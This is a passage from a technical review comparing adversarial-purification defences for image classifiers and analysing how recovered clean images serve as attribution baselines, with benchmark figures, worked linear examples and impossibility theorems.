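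The increase has little to do with the attack. When Liu and Wei replaced the perturbation with harmless random noise of similar size, the distance rose from 1.004 to 3.598, almost the same final distance as with the attack. The model redraws fine detail whether or not anyone has tampered with the image. It brings images closer when they start far enough away. With heavy random noise, the distance fell from 16.05 to 9.31.

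They attribute the restored labels to compression. If the random numbers stay fixed, purification sends a clean image to a new image, which they call the anchor point, and sends slightly altered copies to points close by. A cloud of altered copies shrank from a radius of 1.004 to 0.241. The clean image and its attacked copy therefore end up near each other, even though both have moved away from $x$. If the classifier labels the anchor point correctly, it will often label the purified attack correctly too.

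When the attacker knew the random numbers, accuracy was higher for the methods that compressed small differences more. The deterministic version kept 28% of a small random difference, and the classifier was right on 10.9% of attacked images. The standard version kept 23%, with 23.7% accuracy, and denoising alone kept 20%, with 34.9% accuracy. Liu and Wei could roughly predict these accuracies from the amount of compression and the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier.

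Distance in perceptual features did not predict accuracy in the same way. Liu and Wei measured this distance with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. With 10 noise steps, the standard version brought attacked images closer to the clean ones, but the classifier got only 0.1% of them right. With 150 steps, the images moved further away, and the classifier got 35.3% right.

Compression suggests a test for learned baselines. An experimenter could start one search at $x$ and another at $x_{adv}$, with the same random samples, and measure the distance between the results. If the results nearly coincide, the search has removed the effect of the attack, even if neither result is close to $x$.

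### Recent purifiers

Newer methods mostly try to make diffusion purification faster or to preserve more of the original image. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) trains the model on images that contain adversarial perturbations, so that it learns to go directly from a noisy attacked image to a clean one. It also gives the model edge maps to help preserve outlines. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network classified 96.36% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. With DBLP, it got 94.8% of clean images and 58.4% of images under an ℓ∞-bounded attack right, compared with 92.50% and 42.20% for DiffPure in the same table. Purification takes about 0.2 seconds per image.

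Nguyen and colleagues use more noise instead of less. They argue that keeping the purified image within some distance of the original sample is not enough, because much of that region can belong to the attacker's class. Their method, NADD, steers images into a ring with a minimum and a maximum distance. On ImageNet, it reached 44.23% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with changes of up to 4/255 per value. This was about two percentage points above the previous best result. NADD's use of a minimum distance suggests that closeness alone does not restore the correct label.

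Two other recent methods resemble the learned baseline more closely, because they search for an image by optimisation. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, start at the attacked image, as Ren and colleagues did, and adjust a candidate image $z$ together with a description $p$ of the perturbation. In simplified form, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|D(z+\text{noise}) - z\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\,\phi(p) + \lambda_2\,\|x_{adv} - T(z,p)\|_2^2.$$

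The first term is small when the candidate is realistic according to a diffusion model $D$, and $\phi(p)$ penalises large perturbations. $T(z,p)$ is the candidate with the perturbation applied, so the last term restricts the search to images that the attacker could have turned into $x_{adv}$. The loss for a learned baseline has no equivalent of these three terms.

This method is designed for attacks such as blurring, covering or distorting part of a picture, where the type of attack is known but its settings are not. It averaged 70.8% accuracy against such attacks on a set of traffic-sign photographs, compared with 43.2% for standard purification and 33.8% for training the classifier on attacked images.

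In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) search within a fixed radius of the attacked image. They add noise to each candidate, use a model to remove it, and look for a candidate that the model reconstructs well and whose close neighbours it also reconstructs well. They prove that, under certain assumptions and as the noise gets weaker, the search ends at a local peak in the density of realistic images. A clean photograph need not be at such a peak, a possibility Liu and Wei raise to explain why diffusion models move even slightly altered images away from the originals. Even a perfect search of this kind could therefore miss $x$.

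### Using attributions to correct labels

Ren and colleagues use attacked images to support a method of attribution. Kao, Chen and colleagues, in *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques* (2022), go the other way and use attribution to correct attacked images. Their best method looks for the pixels that most support the wrong label and replaces them with blurred ones:

$$\hat x = M \odot x_{adv} + (1-M) \odot x_{blur}.$$

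The mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. An optimiser guided by integrated gradients chooses the mask to lower the score of the attacker's class. The blurred image serves as a baseline.

The table gives the share of labels corrected after an ℓ∞-limited PGD attack. Mini-ImageNet is a selection of 15 ImageNet classes.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Mini-ImageNet |
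|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the whole image | 43.3% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images | 55.2% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Attribution mask | 89.6% | 77.8% | 57.1% |
| Attribution mask and JPEG compression | 91.0% | 77.8% | 92.9% |

The mask did far better than a full blur, so it matters which pixels the method replaces. On Mini-ImageNet, however, the mask alone did worse than the autoencoder and beat it only when combined with JPEG compression. Versions based on Grad-CAM often did no better than the simpler methods. Kao and colleagues assume that an accurate detector has already picked out the attacked images, so clean images never pass through the correction. They measured labels but not distances, the reverse of the experiment on learned baselines.

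### Attackers who know the defence

All of these accuracies depend on what the attacker knew. Consider a defence in which a purifier $P$ processes every image before it reaches the classifier $f$. An attacker who ignores $P$ looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes $f$ misclassify $x+\delta$, and $P$ may well remove it. An attacker who knows the defence's design can exploit its weaknesses by looking for a perturbation that makes $f$ misclassify the purified image $P(x+\delta)$. High accuracy against the first attacker therefore doesn't show that the defence will withstand the second.

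PGD needs gradients, and purifiers can make them hard to compute. If $P$ has steps without a useful gradient, the attacker can run $P$ normally but replace those steps with a simpler function when calculating the gradient. If $P$ is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. A defence that only hides its gradients can look strong if it hasn't been tested with these techniques.

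DiffPure's measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack. Liu and Wei report that it scored 70.64% on attacked CIFAR-10 images in the original evaluation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* used full gradients averaged over random runs and measured about 46.84%. A later study also gave the attacker the random numbers and measured 16.8%. In Liu and Wei's own experiments, accuracy on attacked images fell from 71.9% to 23.7% when the attacker knew the random numbers, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 86%.

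Researchers disagree about whether that last test is fair, since a real attacker would rarely know the random numbers in advance. Hoang and colleagues concede that the test may be less practical, but value it because it gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy. They made their own purifier deterministic so that its accuracy would not depend on secret randomness.

The denoisers that Gong and colleagues tested had a similar problem. Denoised smoothing restored 92.64% of clean labels against AutoAttack, which they had not used in training, but 27.27% against an attacker who knew the denoiser. CDD-RED fell from 94.58% to 36.29%. The attacks also differed in other ways, so knowledge of the denoiser may not explain the whole drop. But for denoised smoothing, the distance from the clean images hardly changed, from 16.64 to 16.21, so measuring it would not have revealed that the defence had failed.

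Ren and colleagues report no test of learned baselines against an attacker who knows about the search. They attacked the classifier alone and then ran the search. An informed attacker would choose a perturbation that makes the search end at an image with the wrong label. This would take a lot of computation, because each trial perturbation needs a new search or an approximation to one.

The search may also be vulnerable because it depends on the classifier under attack. Nguyen and colleagues warn that when a classifier's predictions guide a purifier, a fooled classifier can push the image deeper into the wrong class. This warning applies less directly to $L_{\text{marginal}}$ on MNIST, which uses the network's features rather than its predicted class. But the attack changes those features too, and an attacker who can compute gradients through them can try to mislead the search.

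### Data, cost and output

The methods differ too much in their networks, attacks and test images to be ranked by accuracy. Their requirements and outputs are easier to compare.

| Method | Needed in advance | Reported computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned baseline | The classifier and a set of inputs | About 1 to 4 hours per search with $L_{\text{Shapley}}$ | A baseline image |
| Denoiser of Gong and colleagues | A classifier and 37,500 pairs of attacked and clean images | Up to about 175 hours of training, then one pass per image | A clean image and a perturbation estimate |
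| Diffusion purification | A model trained on many clean images | 1 to 47 seconds per ImageNet image in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues | A realistic image, usually different on each run |
| Attribution mask of Kao and colleagues | The classifier and a detector of attacks | Not given | A partly blurred image and a mask |

The learned baseline's main advantage is that it needs neither pairs of attacked and clean images nor a model of realistic images, which could help where clean data is scarce. However, unlike a denoiser or diffusion model, the search cannot use thousands of other pictures to determine what a cat's fur should look like.

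A denoiser takes a long time to train but can then be reused on many images, while recovery with a learned baseline requires a new search for each attacked image. Ren and colleagues timed the search for attribution, where a single baseline can serve many inputs, so the time per recovered image could be quite different from their figure.

A learned baseline $b$ gives an estimate of the perturbation, $x_{adv} - b$, although Ren and colleagues did not use it. Adding this estimate to the clean image and checking for the attacker's label, as Gong and colleagues did, would show whether the search had found the part of the perturbation that fools the network. This check and checking the label of $b$ itself would together take two classifier runs per image.

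## Attribution tests and theorems: what a recovered baseline can explain

An attribution method can use a recovered image as its baseline instead of a black or blurred one. The scores then divide up the effect of the attack, not the whole prediction, and any error in the recovery becomes an error in the scores. Ren and colleagues give distances for their recovered images but no attributions computed from them, so the evidence on this use comes from worked examples, related methods and theorems about attribution in general.

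### A linear example

As an example, a classifier with two input variables computes $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ and chooses class A when the output is positive and class B when it is negative. (This example and the derivations from it do not come from the literature.) The clean input is $x = (1, 0.7)$, so the output is 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 and the label is A. An attacker lowers $x_1$ by 0.1 and raises $x_2$ by 0.1, which gives $x_{adv} = (0.9, 0.8)$. The output falls to 2.7 − 3.2 = −0.5, and the label changes to B.

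For a linear model with weights $w_i$, integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree. Both give variable $i$ the score $w_i(x_{adv,i} - b_i)$.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0) | 0 | 2.7 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| Clean input, (1, 0.7) | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Imperfect recovery, (0.95, 0.7) | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.4 | −0.55 |

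With the zero baseline, the scores explain the whole output of −0.5, and $x_1$ has a positive score because it still supports class A after the attack. With the clean baseline, the scores explain only the fall from 0.2 to −0.5, and $x_1$ has a negative score because the attacker lowered it. Both rows are correct, but the first explains why the classifier chose B and the second explains how the attack worked.

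The two explanations are related by addition. With a zero baseline, the clean input's scores are (3, −2.8). Adding the attack's effect, (−0.3, −0.4), gives the attacked input's scores, (2.7, −3.2). For a nonlinear model, the totals still add up, but the individual scores from integrated gradients may not, because the straight line from the zero baseline to the attacked input does not usually pass through the clean input.

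An ordinary attribution map of an attacked image mixes the effects of the attack with those of the rest of the picture. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) shows a handwritten 9 that a network classified as a 4 after an attack. The top stroke of the 9 has a negative score, meaning that it counts against the label 4, presumably because a 4 is often open there. The stroke therefore appears in the map even though the attacker did not add it.

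### How recovery errors reach the scores

The imperfect recovery in the table has the right value for $x_2$, but has moved $x_1$ only half of the way back. It regains the label A and 79% of the lost output, since (0.05 + 0.5)/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.79. The score of $x_1$ is still only half of what it should be. In a linear model, the error for each variable is

$$w_i(x_{adv,i} - b_i) - w_i(x_{adv,i} - x_i) = w_i(x_i - b_i).$$

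Each variable's attribution error depends only on its own weight and recovery error. Dividing the attribution error by the correct score, $w_i\delta_i$, cancels the weight and leaves $(x_i - b_i)/\delta_i$, the recovery error relative to the perturbation. This ratio can be large even when the recovered image looks perfect to a person.

Based on the distances that Ren and colleagues measured, if all the weights had the same absolute value, the ℓ2 norm of the errors in the scores would be 18% of the norm of the correct scores for LeNet, 45% for AlexNet and 93% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

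How much a 93% error damages the map depends on the form of the error. If the search shrank the whole perturbation equally, every score is 7% of its correct value and the pixels are still ranked correctly. If it removed the perturbation but added an unrelated change, the map has almost as much noise as signal. Its cosine similarity to the correct map would then be about 0.73, compared with 1 for a map that differs only in scale. The same calculation for LeNet gives 0.98.

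Label recovery matters here too, because the scores add up to $f(x_{adv}) - f(b)$. If the model still gives the baseline $b$ the attacker's label, with nearly the same output, the total is close to zero, so the scores are either small or cancel out.

Curvature makes the error harder to bound. For integrated gradients, let $g_i(b)$ be the average slope for variable $i$ along the line from $b$ to $x_{adv}$. The error is then

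$$(x_i - b_i)\,g_i(b) + \delta_i\,\big[g_i(b) - g_i(x)\big].$$

The first term is the linear error again. The second arises because moving the baseline also moves the line, and the slopes along the new line may differ, so a pixel can have the wrong score even if its own recovery is perfect. For the function $x_1x_2$ and the inputs above, the correct score of $x_2$ is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The imperfect recovery gives 0.1 × 0.925 = 0.0925, even though it recovers $x_2$ exactly.

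If the gradient changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the second term is no larger than $|\delta_i|\,K\,\|b-x\|_2/2$. But $K$ is usually unknown for a trained network. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, are piecewise linear. Their gradients jump where two pieces meet, so no finite $K$ holds for all inputs.

### Adversarial examples as baselines for clean inputs

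Some researchers have reversed the roles, using adversarial examples as baselines to explain clean images. The best-known method is Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), introduced in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*. Pan, Li and Zhu designed it to use baselines computed from the input and the network, so that researchers don't have to choose between a black image, noise and a blur by hand.

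Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) starts at the clean image and picks a false class. It repeatedly moves every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the false class's score, until the network predicts that class or AGI reaches a step limit. For each pixel, it multiplies the gradient of the true class's score by the pixel's change at each step, sums these products over the path, and reverses the sign. The path can bend, unlike the straight line used by integrated gradients. The resulting pixel scores describe what separates the true class from the chosen false class. For a photograph of a koala in a tree, the map highlights only the koala when the false class is "toilet tissue", but also highlights part of the trunk when it is "polecat".

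To explain the classification as a whole, Pan and colleagues add up the maps for 20 randomly chosen false classes. They justify this by noting that class probabilities always sum to 1, so the slope of the true class equals minus the sum of the other classes' slopes.

Insertion and deletion tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs compared the methods. Insertion starts with a blank image and adds pixels in order of their attribution scores, highest first. The result is the area under the curve of the network's confidence, and higher is better. Deletion removes pixels from the original image in the same order, and a lower area is better. On the Inception-v3 network, AGI had an insertion score of 0.561, compared with 0.294 for integrated gradients with a black baseline. Integrated gradients did better on deletion, with 0.032 against 0.048.

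The plain gradient, which needs no baseline, reached 0.537 on insertion. A linear model suggests why its score was so close to AGI's. (This argument is not from the paper.) Each AGI step moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that lowers the output for the true class, so the score of pixel $i$ is the total movement times $|w_i|$, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight. For the function $3x_1 - 4x_2$, the scores have the ratio 3 to 4 at every input. AGI can therefore give dark pixels nonzero scores, but in this case the scores measure how sensitive the output is to a pixel, not how much the pixel's actual value contributes.

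The warning by Sundararajan and colleagues about artefacts from adversarial baselines applies to AGI. In the linear case the whole map is such an artefact, since the scores depend on the perturbation and not on the picture. Pan and colleagues could reply that the perturbation is relevant to their question, which is what separates two classes. The warning matters less when the input is an attacked image and the baseline is its exact clean original, because the scores should then explain the adversarial pattern in the input. It still applies to a learned baseline that retains part of the attack or contains new patterns from the search.

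AttEXplore (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also adds up gradients along an attack path. It uses transferable attacks, which tend to fool other networks as well, on the idea that these cross more general class boundaries than an attack fitted to a single network. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended it to AttEXplore++ by trying more attacks. The table gives the second paper's insertion and deletion scores for three of its five networks. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the image. MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, a newer type of network than the convolutional Inception-v3.

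| Method | Inception-v3 | MaxViT-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.227 / 0.027 | 0.530 / 0.172 | 0.346 / 0.051 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.293 / 0.021 | 0.643 / 0.112 | 0.428 / 0.035 |
| AGI | 0.423 / 0.042 | 0.608 / 0.166 | 0.425 / 0.069 |
| AttEXplore | 0.461 / 0.029 | 0.588 / 0.129 | 0.472 / 0.061 |
| AttEXplore++ | 0.534 / 0.050 | 0.637 / 0.175 | 0.498 / 0.080 |

The adversarial methods clearly lead in insertion on Inception-v3, but SmoothGrad beats all of them in both tests on MaxViT-T. AttEXplore++ has a worse deletion score than AttEXplore on every network, and its results are somewhat inflated because they use the best attack tried for each network.

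Papers on newer variants report further gains. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) restricts the intermediate images to a local region around the input and reports an average improvement of 38.21% over earlier methods. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) builds attacks from coarse and fine image detail, and its insertion scores are on average 13.02% above AttEXplore's.

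Such gains are hard to interpret. None of the empirical tests of attribution that Sundararajan and colleagues considered could distinguish whether a bad result came from the unnatural images the test creates, a misbehaving network or the attribution method. Insertion and deletion both give the network partial images of a kind absent from its training data.

### Baselines fitted to the network and the image

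Two recent methods search for a new baseline for each image, as Ren and colleagues did for attacked images, but neither is designed to recover a clean original.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG2*, start with a reference image from another class and change the input until the network's internal features resemble those of the reference:

$$\min_{d}\ \big\|h(x+d) - h(x^{r})\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $h$ is the vector of features in the second-to-last layer, $x^r$ is the reference and $d$ is the change to the input. The search ends at the baseline, and the method adds up gradients along the search path. Zhuo and Ge want a baseline to belong to the other class, look realistic and be related to the input. They reject an ordinary PGD example because it usually doesn't look realistic. A perfectly recovered clean image would meet all three requirements, but a poor recovery may still have the attacker's label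 and so not belong to the other class.

On ImageNet, the method scored 0.656 in a test that adds pixels, against 0.476 for integrated gradients with a black baseline. It also agreed better with the known positions of the objects. On maps of faults in silicon wafers, however, a fast approximation of the Shapley value did slightly better in two of the four measures.

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, define absence through the network's parameters. Their method, UNI, has three stages:

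1. It changes the parameters by one step in the direction that most increases the loss on the image. The altered network has "unlearned" some of what it used to classify that image.
2. It searches for a small change to the image that makes the original network respond as the altered network does to the unchanged image. The search minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of class probabilities are.
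3. It uses the changed image as the baseline for integrated gradients.

UNI optimises its baseline to agree with a network that has unlearned the image, and keeps the baseline close to the input by fixing the ℓ2 norm of the change at 0.25. A close baseline helps reduce the error from approximating the integral with a finite sum. Choi and colleagues show that this error grows with the curvature along the line from baseline to input and with the squared distance between them. They needed only 15 steps. A recovered clean image would have the same advantage, but more accurate integration does not correct a wrong baseline.

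The network's confidence should rise steadily along the path from an uninformative baseline to the image. Choi and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfectly steady rise. On ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.97 for UNI and 0.69 for integrated gradients with a black baseline. UNI's insertion score on the same network was 0.64, compared with 0.26 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for AGI.

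Another of their tests measured how well the scores of randomly chosen groups of pixels matched the change in output when those pixels were replaced, which is what people expect an attribution to show. UNI had the highest correlation on most networks, but its correlations were weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18.

Choi and colleagues describe the baseline as featureless and say that it can erase salient features. This is hard to take literally because the change is so small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 norm of 0.25 corresponds to a typical change of 0.0006 per value. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is about a sixth of one brightness level out of 255. This calculation is not from the paper. The network's output may change as if the features were gone, but a person would see the same photograph.

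This also limits what UNI could do for an attacked image. The search would lower the network's confidence in the attacker's class and might restore the correct label, but nothing in the objective steers it towards the clean image $x$. Gong and colleagues' second attack, which targeted the true class, also restored labels without recovering the clean images.

### Tests with a known trigger

Images altered by a backdoor attack, like adversarial images, have a known clean counterpart. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some of the training images and gives those images a false label. The trained network then assigns that label to any image with the trigger. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used such networks to test attributions, since the trigger is known to cause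 the wrong prediction.

They computed an attribution map for the false class, took the highest-scoring pixels and replaced them with the pixels of the clean image. A good map should point to the trigger, so that replacing few pixels is enough. They then measured how many images still had the false label, how much of the trigger the map had found, and how the network's outputs changed. For the true class $y$, the restored share of the output is

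$$\frac{f_y(\hat x) - f_y(\tilde x)}{f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde x)},$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde x$ the image with the trigger and $\hat x$ the partly restored one. This is the same calculation that gave 79% in the linear example. A similar ratio measures how much of the false class's extra output is left.

Yang and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. AGI and SmoothGrad were the best at finding important pixels, but AGI's results were unstable because it picks false classes at random. All nine methods were better at lowering the output for the false class than at restoring the output for the true one. They had anticipated this problem for methods derived from attacks, which may find pixels that weaken the false class without finding what the trigger did to the true one, so they combined both outputs in one measure.

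The benchmark could also test learned baselines. If a visible trigger covers a small area and the baseline is the exact clean image, integrated gradients gives every pixel outside that area a score of zero, so ranking pixels by absolute score would find the trigger almost by definition. It would be more useful to compare a learned baseline with a black one, to see how much of this advantage remains when the recovery is imperfect. Even a good result might not carry over to adversarial perturbations, because a backdoor is a response the network learned in training, whereas PGD exploits a network that nobody has tampered with.

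### Small input changes can alter the map

An attacker can also target the explanation. Choi and colleagues searched for changes of at most 8/255 per value that altered an attribution map as much as possible without changing the label. They then counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. For integrated gradients the share was between 15% and 26%, depending on the network. UNI did better, but it too lost about 60% of its top pixels. (The paper gives identical figures for two of its six networks, ResNet-18 and Swin-T, which looks like a copying mistake.)

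In a linear model with a fixed baseline, changing a pixel by 8/255 changes its score by at most $(8/255)|w_i|$, or about $0.03|w_i|$, which is too small to explain this instability. Most of the instability must therefore come from slopes that change over short distances, which the second term in the error formula above captures.

This is worrying for recovered baselines, because the one on CIFAR-10 still had a typical error of about 5 levels per value, not far below the 8 levels allowed in the test. But the test searches for the worst possible change to the input, while a recovery error changes the baseline, at the other end of the line, and there is no reason to expect that change to be the worst possible. Running the recovery several times with different random samples and comparing the maps from the resulting baselines would test the effect directly.

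### An impossibility theorem

Attribution has a more basic limit, even with an exact clean baseline and a stable map. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a variable's attribution score reveals how the model's output would respond to a small change in that variable. For example, a positive score for income might suggest that earning more would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. They proved that, under two conditions, such conclusions may be no more reliable than guessing.

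The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. Suppose the question concerns values of variable $j$ within a radius $r$ of $x_j$. The conditions are:

- The variable is continuous, and the baseline has values outside the interval from $x_j - r$ to $x_j + r$.
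- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this.

Now consider any rule that uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours inside the interval, such as rising and falling. Its sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the worst-case probability of not reporting it when the first is present. The theorem states that

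$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which a coin toss also achieves.

Three one-variable models with invented numbers illustrate the reason. In each, the input is 1, the radius is 0.1, and the output is linear between the values in the table.

| | Output at 0 | at 0.9 | at 0.95 | at 1 | at 1.1 | Score, baseline 0 | Score, baseline 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 | 0.05 |
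| Model B | 0 | 2.1 | 2.05 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | −0.05 |
| Model C | 0 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.05 |

With one variable, completeness fixes the score at $f(x) - f(b)$. Models A and B have opposite slopes at the input, but both score 2 with a zero baseline. Whatever a model's behaviour near the input, we can adjust its behaviour further away to produce the same score.

The theorem's first condition requires the baseline to lie outside the interval, and a recovered baseline may lie inside it. An attack of at most 8/255 leaves every pixel within about 0.031 of its clean value. For questions about changes of up to 0.1, an exact clean baseline is therefore inside the interval, and the proof does not apply. In the table, the baseline 0.95 does distinguish A from B. But for questions about changes of 0.01, the clean value is outside the interval for any pixel that the attacker moved by more than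 0.01.

An attribution can still be wrong when the theorem does not apply. Models A and C have the same score with the closer baseline, but raising the input above 1 increases A's output and decreases C's. The score describes only the model's behavior between the baseline and the input. With many pixels, interactions between them add further ambiguity.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks for each data set. They asked whether raising a variable would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were all close to random guessing. They tried integrated gradients with two baselines, zero and the minimum value of each variable. The minimum was generally better, though both were often near chance. They displayed results for changes of up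 to 10% of a variable's range, so an exact clean baseline after the CIFAR-10 attack would have been inside their intervals, but they did not test that case because their baselines were fixed.

They propose instead to define the question exactly and then query the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations can determine whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels, such as those of a watermark, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the model's output can change.

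Querying the classifier directly can also show which features must be restored to correct the label, which the scores alone don't show. In the linear example, both features must be restored, although the scores (−0.3, −0.4) might suggest that restoring $x_2$ is enough. Restoring only $x_2$ gives an output of 2.7 − 2.8 = −0.1, and restoring only $x_1$ gives 3 − 3.2 = −0.2, so the label is still wrong in both cases. Anyone with a recovered image can run this test by copying groups of its pixels into the attacked image.

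### Replies from defenders of attribution

One reply is that the theorem expects too much of attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks that explain their own predictions, considers it unsurprising that a linear summary cannot capture a highly non-linear model. It regards its own impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions with one group of correlated variables, as the more serious problem. Its solution is to score groups of variables instead of single ones, and it proves a positive result for these group scores. For attacked images, this would mean attributing the error to regions, which also suits perturbations whose pixels have an effect only in combination.

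*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) challenges the usual axioms of feature attribution. It proves that methods satisfying them tend to produce similar attributions, and it rebuilds attribution from simpler definitions. If the axioms cause the problem, a better baseline cannot fix it, because completeness requires the scores to sum to $f(x) - f(b)$ for any baseline $b$.

A third defence is that completeness concerns a difference in output that has already occurred, so the scores need not predict what further changes would do, which is the subject of the theorem. Sundararajan and colleagues value completeness where people use a model's output as a number, such as an insurance premium. It also suits explaining an attack, where the difference to explain is the one between $f(x_{adv})$ and $f(x)$. How that difference is divided among the input features still depends on the attribution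 method.

In response to this dependence on definitions, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists five choices behind every attribution, including the reference and the path, and offers a ten-item checklist for reporting them. If the reference is a recovered baseline, calling it "the clean image" would be inadequate, because a reader would also need to know how the researcher recovered it, what label the network gives it and, where the original is available, how far it still is from the original.

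*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of variables can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the variables are strongly correlated. The proof relies on there being several models that fit the data about equally well but rank the variables differently. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so two equally accurate classifiers may well rank them differently. An explanation of one attack on one network can still be correct, but the theorem is a reason not to assume that the same pixels would matter in a retrained copy.
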